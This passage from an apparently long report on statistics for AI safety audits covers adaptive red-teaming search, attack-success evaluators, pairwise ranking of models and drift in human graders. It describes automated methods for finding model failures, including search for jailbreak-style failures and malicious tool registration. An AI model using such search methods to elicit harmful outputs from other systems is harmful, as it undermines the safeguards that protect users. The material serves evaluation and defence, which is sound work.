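| Real Toxicity Prompts | 34.1 | 24.0 | 50.6 | 59.1 |

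Selecting by predicted harm beat random selection on five pools and did worse on the sixth. An offensive prompt doesn't always get an offensive reply, and the correlation between prompt and reply offensiveness scores was only 0.24 to 0.46 on the four pools where Lee and colleagues report it. A fixed rule can't adjust when its ratings are misleading. The adaptive version with ratings could use the replies to adjust how much it relied on the ratings, which probably explains why it did well even on the sixth pool. But it hardly improved on the fixed rule on two of the pools.

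These gains are far larger than those from selective grading in estimation. On the Bloom pool, the adaptive method without ratings found about 13 times as many failures as random selection. Liu, Liu and colleagues, who aimed for a precise estimate, saved 22.9% of labels on average.

### Selection by uncertainty

A search that only follows predicted harm may keep returning to the first weakness it finds. Lee and colleagues therefore also favour prompts whose scores are hard to predict. They rank candidates by expected improvement, which is the average of

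max(score − reference, 0)

over the scores that the model considers plausible. Leaving aside an adjustment for diversity, the reference is 0 once the search has found an offensive reply. Suppose the model predicts −0.1 for one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second prompt looks less harmful, but its expected improvement is ten times as large (0.084 against 0.008) because its score could easily be well above 0. The method never raises the reference above 0, so it goes on collecting failures and doesn't hold out for one worse than all the others.

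*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose between categories of risk. One model writes the tests, the target model responds and a third model judges the responses. The system first tests every category once. After that, it mostly uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible failure rate at random for each category and tests the category with the highest draw. For a category with f failures in n tests, the draw comes from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which narrows as tests accumulate. A category with no failures in one test gets a higher draw than a category with three failures in ten tests about 46% of the time, but only about 1% of the time after 20 tests without a failure.

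Zhang and colleagues report that this system found a higher share of failures than fixed prompts did in every model tested with both. But both research teams combined selection by uncertainty with other changes, so their results don't show how much the selection contributed. Selecting by uncertainty alone would work poorly for finding failures, because it would favour outputs with even odds of being unsafe over outputs that are almost certainly unsafe.

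A search can also take into account how each grade would help find later failures. Suppose one output has a 35% chance of being unsafe and resembles nothing else in the pool, while another has a 30% chance and resembles 200 ungraded outputs. A rule based only on the next grade would choose the first. Choosing the second may be better, because an "unsafe" grade would point to many more likely failures. Garnett and colleagues proved that rules that plan more grades ahead can outperform those that plan fewer by any margin, although the best possible rule takes a great deal of computation.

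### Selection by diversity

Ten different failures are more useful to a developer than fifty copies of one. Lee and colleagues lower a prompt's score if its wording overlaps with prompts that have already produced failures. They measure the overlap with Self-BLEU, which averages how closely each text in a set matches the others, so a lower figure means more variety.

On the OPT-66B pool, the successful prompts had a Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) of 47.3 under random selection and 52.2 under selection by predicted harm. The adaptive method with ratings had a higher yield than the predicted-harm rule and slightly more variety (51.0). Without ratings, it had the most variety (44.3), but only 11.4% of its prompts succeeded, compared with 52.5% with ratings. A team that prefers variety may therefore have to accept finding many fewer failures.

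Self-BLEU compares only wording, so two differently worded prompts that expose the same weakness count as diverse. Zhang and colleagues instead require the test-writing model to vary features such as the domain, language or format, and to record what it changed so that reviewers can check. Even so, when they tested models that use software tools, one weakness, the registration of malicious tools, dominated both the tests and the failures. The number of failures can therefore be much higher than the number of separate problems.

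### Why the share of failures found is not a failure rate

On the Bloom pool, the same chatbot's measured failure rate was 0.8%, 7.8%, 10.3% or 12.4%, depending on the rule used to select prompts. Only the 0.8% figure estimates the failure rate for the whole pool. Weighting can't correct the 7.8% figure, because its selection rule excluded every lower-rated prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' results vary even more. They tested one model, Kimi K2.6, using the same seven models to write the tests and to judge the results. On fixed prompts, its failure rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. Under adaptive search, it ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of test-writing model accounted for 73.9% of the variation between searches and the choice of judge for 5.6%. Particular pairings of the two accounted for the rest. So the 77% reflects the test-writing model's skill at finding failures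 as well as Kimi K2.6's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly warn that such figures don't show how often failures occur in use.

A search result is also not an upper limit on the failure rate. In another of their experiments, Kimi's average risk score for following instructions was 0.169 out of 5 under adaptive search and 0.518 on fixed prompts. The tests differed, and those in the search may have been easier in that category.

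An auditor can obtain a failure rate by running a small random sample alongside the search. Suppose again that the judge can split the borderline stratum into halves with unsafe rates of 50% and 10%. The auditor spends 300 grades searching the riskier half and finds 150 unsafe outputs. She then draws 100 outputs at random from the 9,700 that nobody has graded. About 5.5% of those 9,700 are unsafe, so she expects to find five or six. Her estimate of the total is

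150 + 97 × (unsafe outputs in the random sample)

because each randomly chosen output represents 97 ungraded ones. This averages 680, the true number, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on the failure rate. Had she spent all 400 grades on the search, she would have found about 45 more failures but learned nothing about the rate.

The random sample also provides an estimate of what the search missed, here about 530 unsafe outputs still among the 9,700. Lee and colleagues' random selection likewise implies that about 8,000 of the million Bloom prompts would draw an offensive reply. Their adaptive method without ratings found about 2,060, roughly a quarter.

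A small random sample can only set a loose upper limit on the rate of very rare harms. If 100 random outputs contain no failures, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but she can't tell 1% from 0.01%. The red-teaming search may still have found failures, which proves that they exist.

A failure rate also has to be measured over a defined set of outputs. A search that generates new prompts as it runs doesn't provide one, so the auditor has to draw the random sample from somewhere else, such as a month of ordinary conversations. The rate then applies only to those conversations.

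### What counts as harmful

The results of both the search and the random sample depend on what counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues count excessive refusals, invented facts and poorly expressed uncertainty as well as harmful help, so a failure in their results does not necessarily mean dangerous assistance. When they started from established tests of harmful behaviour, their search had high failure rates for excessive refusal and invented facts, and one of the lowest for giving in to attempts to bypass refusals.

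Many red-teaming studies don't define harm themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none (some papers did more than one of these).

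Wan and colleagues then applied eight automatic evaluators from those papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3, two older Meta models. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and judged 4.2% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 5.0% of those on Llama-3 successful. The success rates measured by the evaluators ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight labelled 918 responses unsuccessful and 10 successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled successful. Evaluators can therefore agree on most responses but disagree about most of the successful attacks.

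The evaluators disagreed partly because they used different criteria. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. The researcher's rule depended on the severity of the request. Steps for weapons or hacking counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could cause harm. Results also depended on the cutoff. One evaluator scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate it measured fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only a 5 counted, rather than any score of 3 or more.

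The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark classified 4.4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 1.9% of those on Llama-3 as successful. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. Only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The hand labels showed little difference between the models.

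OpenAI's tool also made obvious errors. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses it flagged that the researcher had not counted, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. In a random sample, such errors inflate the failure rate by a limited amount, but an adaptive search guided by the same tool could steer towards more such refusals and report a growing list of harmless responses as failures.

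### Disagreement among graders

Human graders can agree closely about red-team results. In Van Doren and Ford's *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 26 people wrote 726 prompts for four models, and 17 others rated the 2,904 responses for harm on a five-point scale without knowing which model had produced them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.80. Van Doren and Ford attribute a lower alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to that model's many refusals. Such measures tend to fall when nearly all responses deserve the same grade, because graders have little variation to agree about.

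Other studies found more disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labeled responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The researchers also took 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated, fitted simple rules to each person's labels, and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the model had responded safely. Others thought changing the subject was not enough, or objected when the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Better training would help with the misunderstanding, but the other two disagreements call for a clearer policy.

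A grader may also judge similar material inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

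The choice of graders can change both which outputs a search counts as failures and the failure rate estimated from a random sample. If different panels grade the search results and the random sample, the auditor may mistake a difference between panels for a difference between outputs. She can avoid this by having one panel grade both sets in a single mixed queue, although a queue with many failures may itself affect how people grade.

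## Choosing which pairs of outputs to compare

Graders can also read two outputs and say which is worse. An auditor can use these comparisons to rank replies by harm, or to rank two models by their replies to the same prompts. A strict grader and a lenient one may disagree about whether either reply is unsafe but still pick the same one as worse, so comparisons are less affected by some changes in graders' standards. But comparisons only produce a ranking, and even the least harmful of 100 replies could be unsafe, so an auditor who needs a failure rate must also collect some grades for individual replies.

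Ten models form 45 pairs, and 100 outputs form 4,950. Graders can rarely compare every pair often enough to be sure of the result, so the auditor has to choose which pairs to give them.

### What one comparison reveals

Most ranking methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If items i and j have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, the chance that i beats j is

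p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Suppose graders compare the same two items n times. The share of comparisons that i wins has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. To convert an error in that share into an error in the score difference, one divides by the slope of the formula, which is how fast p changes as the difference changes. The slope also happens to be p(1 − p), so the variance of the estimated difference is

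[p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)]² = 1 / [n × p(1 − p)]

Each comparison therefore adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate. Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information.

| Score difference | Chance that the higher-scoring item wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match one between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
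| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |

When one reply explains how to make a bomb and the other explains how to make pasta, everyone can predict which one graders will rate as worse, so the comparison gives little information about how much worse it is.

This is information about the size of the difference. If the auditor only wants to know which item is ahead, a few comparisons are usually enough for a pair 3 points apart, but a pair 0.1 apart would need about 1,600 before the expected lead reached twice its standard error. A rule that always picks the closest pair can therefore use many of the available comparisons on near-ties whose order may not matter.

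### Rules for choosing the next pair

Adaptive comparative judgement, a method of assessing schoolwork, pairs pieces of work with similar scores. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes its development by a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, between 2004 and 2010. The first four rounds worked like a Swiss chess tournament, with random pairs at the start and then pairs with the same number of wins. After that, the software re-estimated the scores after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 points apart, where the stronger piece had odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. Such a pair provides 90% of the information that a pair with equal scores would, and is easier to judge. In the main trial, 28 judges ranked 357 design portfolios using 3,416 comparisons, about 5% of the possible pairs.

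Early scores are unreliable, so two items with similar scores may have very different true scores. To account for this, *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) uses a rule that picks the item whose score has the largest standard error, then draws an opponent at random, favouring those with similar scores. While the item's score is uncertain, the opponent can come from almost anywhere on the scale, but the range narrows as results accumulate.

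Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule selects by uncertainty about pairs. It gives each pair a weight of

√(p(1 − p)/n) − √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has. This is how much one more vote should reduce the standard error of the pair's win rate. An evenly matched pair with 10 votes gets about 30 times the weight of one with 100 votes. By contrast, an even match gets only 2.3 times the weight of a 95-to-5 mismatch with the same number of votes. The rule therefore mostly evens out the vote counts.

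Dueling bandits are rules for finding the best option through pairwise comparisons while using as few comparisons as possible on poor options. A typical rule keeps a confidence interval for each pair's win rate. It drops an option once another has clearly beaten it, and it tests the current leader against the rival that could most plausibly still beat it. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B. An ordinary 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, which excludes an even match. A rule that checks after every comparison needs a wider interval, so it would make more comparisons before dropping B. Standard versions assume that win rates never change, but others allow for changing preferences.

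A simulation in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* tested a rule with the same goal. It ranked ten models from 10,000 comparisons, using a reward model (an AI model that scores replies) in place of the graders. When the researchers chose pairs uniformly at random, they could confirm the best model and rule out the other nine in 38% of 200 runs. The success rate rose to 52% when they devoted 90% of the comparisons to pairs that included a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best. The rule would be less useful to an auditor who wants the whole ranking, because it does not prioritize ordering the models already ruled out.

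### When the choice of pairs changes the ranking

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, selecting some pairs more often than others affects only the precision of the scores. In practice, one model may be safer on medical questions and another on questions about weapons, so a single score for each can't predict every win rate.

Suppose an auditor compares three models to see which gives safer replies. Model A wins 55% of comparisons against B and 60% against C, while B wins 90% against C. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because A would need a higher score than B to win most of their comparisons, and it should then beat C more often than B does.

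If the auditor compares every pair equally often, the fitted scores put B 0.29 points ahead of A because of B's large margin over C. If she instead devotes 80% of her comparisons to the close pair, A and B, an ordinary fit puts A ahead by 0.12. Even with more data, the two designs would still rank A and B in opposite orders.

Inverse-probability weighting removes the effect of the selection rule. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 comparisons, of which 800 are between A and B and 100 are for each of the other pairs. Each A–B result counts 1/0.8 = 1.25, and every other result counts 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted wins are then

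A: 440 × 1.25 + 60 × 10 = 1,150

B: 360 × 1.25 + 90 × 10 = 1,350

B leads again, as it does when all pairs have an equal chance of selection.

Giving every pair equal importance is a choice, however. A beats both of its rivals head to head, so a dueling bandit algorithm designed to find an option that beats every rival would choose A. A would also rank first if C were removed from the comparison. The auditor should therefore decide in advance whether she wants the model that beats every rival or the one with the best overall record.

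The ten-model simulation shows how much weighting can matter. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals for all 45 score differences and recorded how often each interval contained the true value. The table gives the lowest of these 45 rates. Under every rule, 10% of the comparisons were between pairs chosen uniformly at random.

| Rule for the other 90% of comparisons | Without weights | With weights |
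|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule, favouring the top 30% | 72% | 88% |

The 2024 rule works without weights because it selects pairs almost equally often. Under the top-five rule, a pair outside the top five has only a 0.22% chance of being selected for each comparison, so it receives about 22 of the 10,000 comparisons, and each of those has a weight of 450.

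### Adding an automatic judge to the ranking

Rankings can be very uncertain even on a popular voting site. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* reports that in October 2026, on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, the leading model's rank set (the range of positions consistent with the votes) ran from 1 to 29. The rank sets of the top five models contained 27 positions on average.

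A rank set is calculated from confidence intervals for all the score differences, which are made wide enough to hold simultaneously. If 3 of a model's 39 rivals are clearly better and 12 are clearly worse, its rank set runs from 4 to 28. On the mathematics leaderboard, 28 rivals were not clearly worse than the leader.

The researchers' method, PP-Rank, narrows these ranges with an automatic judge. It uses human comparisons with known selection probabilities, a larger set of prompts that no person has judged, and the judge's predicted preferences for both. For each pair of models, it calculates

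λ × average of (f − p) over the extra prompts
+ average of (R/π) × [(Y − p) − λ(f − p)] over the human comparisons

Y is 1 if the grader prefers the first model's reply, 0 if she prefers the second's and 0.5 for a tie. f is the judge's prediction of that preference, and p is the win rate implied by the current scores. As before, R stands for selection and π for its probability, but now they apply to pairs. λ sets how much the method relies on the judge. PP-Rank solves for the scores at which each model's total across all its pairs is zero, with the sign reversed for pairs in which it is the second model.

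This correction works the same way as the one for single outputs. For a pair with p = 0.6, f = 0.7, π = 0.1 and λ = 1, the human part contributes (0.4 − 0.1)/0.1 = 3 if the grader prefers the first model and (−0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = −7 if she prefers the second. If the judge is right that 70% of people prefer the first model, these contributions average 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. If the judge is wrong on average, the human part has a nonzero average, which corrects the error that the judge introduces through the extra prompts.

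PP-Rank chooses λ to minimise the total variance of the scores. With a useless judge, λ shrinks towards zero and the method relies on the human comparisons. In large samples, the variance is therefore never higher than with human comparisons alone.

In the ten-model simulation, adding judge predictions for 30,000 extra prompts lowered the mean squared error by 36%, about as much as collecting 55% more comparisons would have. The ranking improved less. The average rank set shrank from 2.07 positions to 1.87, and the method recovered the exact order in 36% of runs, up from 29%. Combined with the rule that concentrated on first place, the method confirmed the best model in 74% of runs, up from 52%. But the predictions came from averaging ten AI judges' scores to predict another AI model's preferences, and this approach might predict human views of harm less well.

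PP-Rank can also save money by choosing cheap models more often. The researchers simulated four models with prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text). They lowered the minimum selection probability as far as the judge's accuracy allowed without losing precision. The saving depended heavily on how closely the judge's predictions matched the true preference rates.

| Correlation between judge and true preference rates | Cost saving |
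|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

These savings are in the cost of running the models. The number of human comparisons stayed at 5,000, so the graders' work didn't fall.

An auditor can't let the chance of choosing any pair for human grading shrink to zero, however good the judge seems. To see the problem behind the researchers' theorem, suppose the chance of choosing a certain pair at step t is 1/√t. Graders will have seen the pair about 200 times after 10,000 comparisons and about 2,000 times after a million. The total number of comparisons has grown a hundredfold, but the number for this pair has grown only tenfold, so the standard error of its win rate falls by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. A fixed judge can't make up the difference, because only human comparisons of that pair show how wrong the judge is about it.

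The theorem still allows estimates that improve more slowly. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the auditor could also infer the missing win rate from other pairs. The researchers make one exception, for a judge that reproduces every individual human choice, but no judge can do this when people's choices are partly unpredictable.

### High reliability from random results

Users of adaptive comparative judgement usually report its precision as scale separation reliability. This is an estimate of how much of the variation in the scores is real:

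(variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of (9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays ranked by 23 teachers and examiners. These figures seemed to show that the method was more reliable than conventional marking.

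Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, challenged this with simulations showing that adaptive selection could produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the comparison results were random.

Suppose graders decide every comparison among 100 outputs by tossing a coin. After four Swiss rounds, about six outputs have won every time and about six have lost every time. If later pairs are random, the lucky winners meet average opponents and lose half the time, so their scores move back toward the average. Under adaptive selection, they mostly meet other lucky winners. They still lose half the time, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that result for a strong item facing strong opponents, so their scores stay high. The scores end up more spread out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. When graders do judge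 quality, the same process exaggerates the real differences. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* reports Bramley's finding that a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as 0.95.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then tested the effect with real examiners. They used 150 essays from a national English exam for 16-year-olds, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, and had separate groups judge adaptive and random pairs. Adaptive selection gave a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 when corrected using a subset of the essays in which examiners compared every possible pair. This was still higher than the 0.70 from random selection, so some of the adaptive method's advantage may have been real. But the scores from random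 pairs agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, which suggests that random selection didn't produce a worse ranking.

The software's developers found a similar problem themselves. Kimbell, who had worked on the original project, reports that they asked two teams to rank the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95. If that had been right, the two teams' scores should have had a correlation of about 0.95, but it was only 0.64. (Two earlier studies of mathematics work had found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, close to their reported reliability of around 0.9.)

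In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch proposed a correction on the developers' behalf. In their simulations, the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points between paired items, and ignoring the reliability figure until each item had been compared at least 15 times with a gap of 1.5, or 12 times with a gap of 2.5. Kimbell says that Bramley accepted the 1.5-point version but still asked whether adaptive selection was worthwhile. The wider gap loses much of the advantage of adaptive selection. At 1.5 points, a comparison provides 60% of the maximum information, compared with 90% at the original 0.67, so judges must make three comparisons to learn what they previously learned from two.

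Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, traced part of the problem to how software calculates the scores. An item that wins every comparison would have an infinite score, so programs pull extreme results towards the middle. The usual method adjusts the number of wins by

0.3 × (1 − 2 × share of comparisons won)

Under adaptive selection, a top item may win only half of its comparisons because its opponents are also strong. The adjustment is then zero, although this is when the item's score most needs to be reduced. Hamilton and Tawn replaced the share of comparisons won with the item's predicted win rate against the whole field. If that rate is 90%, the adjustment removes 0.24 wins. In their simulations of 100 items and 20 Swiss rounds, this was the only one of four adjustments that effectively reduced the bias. They also simulated new assessments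 from the estimated scores to measure how far the estimates overshot, then subtracted the excess. This removed most of the bias while still comparing closely matched items.

### Reporting reliability in a safety audit

An auditor who ranks outputs by harm could repeat the exam researchers' mistake, especially if she stops once the reliability figure reaches a target, because a stretched scale reaches it early. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, guidance from the product that now uses the Goldsmiths algorithm, recommends starting with about 10 comparisons per item and adding more if reliability is below 0.8. It cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than a hundred datasets and notes that 10 won't always be enough. But 10 is below the minimum of 12 to 15 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch set for trusting the figure. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022)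 recommends 41 comparisons per item even with random pairs, based on simulations of 20 to 100 items. It also warns that the formula can overstate reliability when judges apply different standards.

A safer check is to have two groups of graders rank the same outputs separately and report the correlation between their scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list a version of this, split-halves reliability, as one of the two widely used estimates. Each group should have its own sequence of pairs. If the auditor instead splits a single adaptive session in half afterwards, the same early chance results will have influenced which pairs appear in both halves, so the correlation may be too high.

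The auditor should also say how varied the outputs were. With a standard error of 0.67, reliability is 0.95 if the scores have a standard deviation of 3, but only 0.55 if the standard deviation is 1. Adding some obviously harmless and some obviously dangerous replies would raise reliability without improving the order of the borderline ones. High reliability also doesn't show that graders were judging the right thing. They might agree closely because they all picked the ruder reply instead of the more dangerous one.

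Finally, she can reserve perhaps 10% of comparisons for random pairs and leave them out when she fits the scores. If two outputs' scores are 3 points apart, the higher-scored one should win 95% of the time. If it wins only 80% of the time in the reserved comparisons, the real difference is about 1.4 points. The adaptive scale is then about twice as long as it should be, and she should correct it before reporting any reliability figure.

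## How graders' standards change during grading work

The selection methods described so far assume that graders keep the same standard. Most evidence on whether people do this comes from two fields outside AI, exam marking and medical imaging, where organisations keep dated records of many thousands of judgements.

### Severity shifts in exam marking

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied people marking an essay from the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test. They estimated each marker's severity in five successive periods and found that markers drifted towards the mean, so strict markers became milder and lenient ones stricter. Team leaders received feedback on severity during the marking and passed it on, so time alone may not have caused the convergence. The same pattern can also arise by chance, because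 a marker who looks extremely strict in one period probably looks that way partly by luck and will tend to look less extreme in the next.

This kind of drift could leave an audit's overall failure rate unchanged. Suppose two graders read equal shares of similar outputs. If one goes from failing 5% to 7%, and the other from 9% to 7%, the average stays at 7%. The auditor would have to look at each grader's failure rate separately to notice the change.

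Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition exam, which American school students take for university credit. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which treats each mark as the result of the essay's quality, the marker's severity and the difficulty of reaching each point on the scale. As marking progressed, some markers became significantly more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the points on the scale.

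A change in how graders use a scale doesn't always matter to a safety audit. Suppose graders rate harm from 1 to 5 and the auditor counts 4 and 5 as failures. The failure rate stays the same if a grader starts giving 4s to outputs that used to get 5s, but it falls if the grader starts giving 3s to outputs that used to get 4s.

When scores change over time, field data rarely show whether the markers or the material changed. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) points out this problem in two years of scores for 458 teachers, where a trend could come from the teaching or from the observers. A study of practical exams in medicine, *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, avoided the problem by including filmed performances, which examiners saw at different points in the sequence. Examiners scored the same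 films 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when the films came late in the sequence than when they came early. The ordinary exam scores showed no significant linear trend, and earlier research on such exams had found that scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

Changes in markers' standards over longer periods can have a tiny effect on final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes research by the company's own staff on a test used in several US states. The researchers compared markers' scores with expert scores for benchmark answers in three rounds of testing from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, and marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. On essays, markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers estimated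 that these changes together moved students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points long.

The final scores probably moved so little because they combine many items and some of the shifts cancelled out. A failure rate is more sensitive to shifts in graders' standards because it depends on a single cutoff that few outputs exceed. Suppose perceived harmfulness follows a bell curve across outputs, and graders fail the worst 6.8%. If they lowered their threshold by 0.35 standard deviations, the failure rate would rise to 12.7%.

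### Fatigue and practice

CIFAR-10H is a set of labels that 2,571 online workers gave to 10,000 small photographs of things such as cats, ships and trucks. Each worker labelled 200 photographs in sequence, with ten attention checks mixed in. The correct label for each photograph never changes, so a fall in accuracy means that workers have become less reliable, not that they have changed their view of what counts as a cat.

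*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* compares each worker's first 100 labels with their last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the attention checks. For a worker of average accuracy, a drop that large would happen by chance in fewer than one session in a thousand, though it would happen more often for a less accurate worker. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs don't explain the declines.

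These workers did not all tire gradually. One was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another, who passed nine of the ten checks, fell to about 15% accuracy between about the 100th and 120th photographs and then recovered. With one check for every 20 photographs, a lapse that short would probably include only one check. A third improved at first, which suggests that practice helped, then declined in the second half of the session and partly recovered.

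Experts' performance can also go up and down. *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* analysed readings of mammograms (breast X-rays) by 197 radiologists in a workshop, where a third of the cases were malignant. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared, varied with the time of day:

| Time of day | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Early morning (8 to 10) | 82.7% |
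| Late morning | 71.7% |
| Mid-afternoon (2 to 4) | 81.4% |
| Late afternoon (4 to 6) | 74.0% |

Fatigue that kept building all day would not produce this pattern, although fatigue with a rest at lunch might. The kind of drift is also unclear. If the radiologists had only become quicker to call a case suspicious, they should have raised more false alarms and also found more cancers, but the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. However, the study's overall measure of accuracy did not change significantly either.

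*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* also summarises a 2021 analysis by Vosshenrich and colleagues of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. They compared the trainee's first version of each report with the final version reviewed by senior staff. The two versions tended to become less similar over the working day. Similarity partly recovered around midday, but this recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because senior staff may also rewrite a correct report to make it clearer.

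Two studies of breast screening suggest that graders' standards can drift in either direction. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,937,312 readings in Norway from 2012 to 2018. After adjusting for time of day and weekday, both correct and mistaken positive findings were less common later in a batch, which looks like a shift towards clearing more cases. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (2022) describes a study in which less experienced radiologists asked for more follow-up images later in the day. Radiologists with more than five years' experience showed no such increase. An auditor therefore can't assume that graders will fail more outputs, or fewer, as the day goes on, and new graders' standards may change differently from those of experienced graders.

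### Criteria change in the EvalGen study

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool to help developers write automatic checks for model outputs. In 2024, they watched nine industry practitioners use it in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. They asked the practitioners to judge how well a model had extracted names, such as company names, from 100 tweets.

Participants first looked over the outputs. Seven then asked a language model to suggest criteria, though one wrote a criterion first. The other two graded five to ten outputs before seeing any suggestions. Participants edited the suggested list and gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while the tool generated possible checks and looked for those that best matched the grades. Some stopped after ten grades, and others continued for up to ten minutes.

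Shankar and colleagues found that five of their nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and that the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. They describe the cause as a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

The participants' rule against hashtags became unclear during grading, for example when a tweet contained "#Nike" and the model listed "Nike" as a company. One participant thought the model should not extract names from hashtags. Another wanted the name but not the symbol. A third reconsidered the rule after noticing that the model sometimes kept the symbol and sometimes dropped it. One of the two participants who had graded first said that grading revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started from the criteria, thought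 the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Some of the changes may have corrected oversights. Participants gave each output a single overall grade, and three of them found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once. A participant who first applied a criterion when grading the tenth output may have already held it and forgotten to apply it earlier.

A grader's views can also change without their grades changing. One participant twice failed an output that they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

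This was a small qualitative study with no comparison group. The participants wrote their own criteria as they went, while safety graders usually receive someone else's rubric. The study is therefore better evidence of how people form a standard than of how they depart from an established one.

### Later tests with AI-generated text

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured severity and criteria separately. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was repeated in the second round without participants knowing in advance. Participants scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The researchers then regressed the overall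 score on the eight quality scores to estimate how much weight each quality carried.

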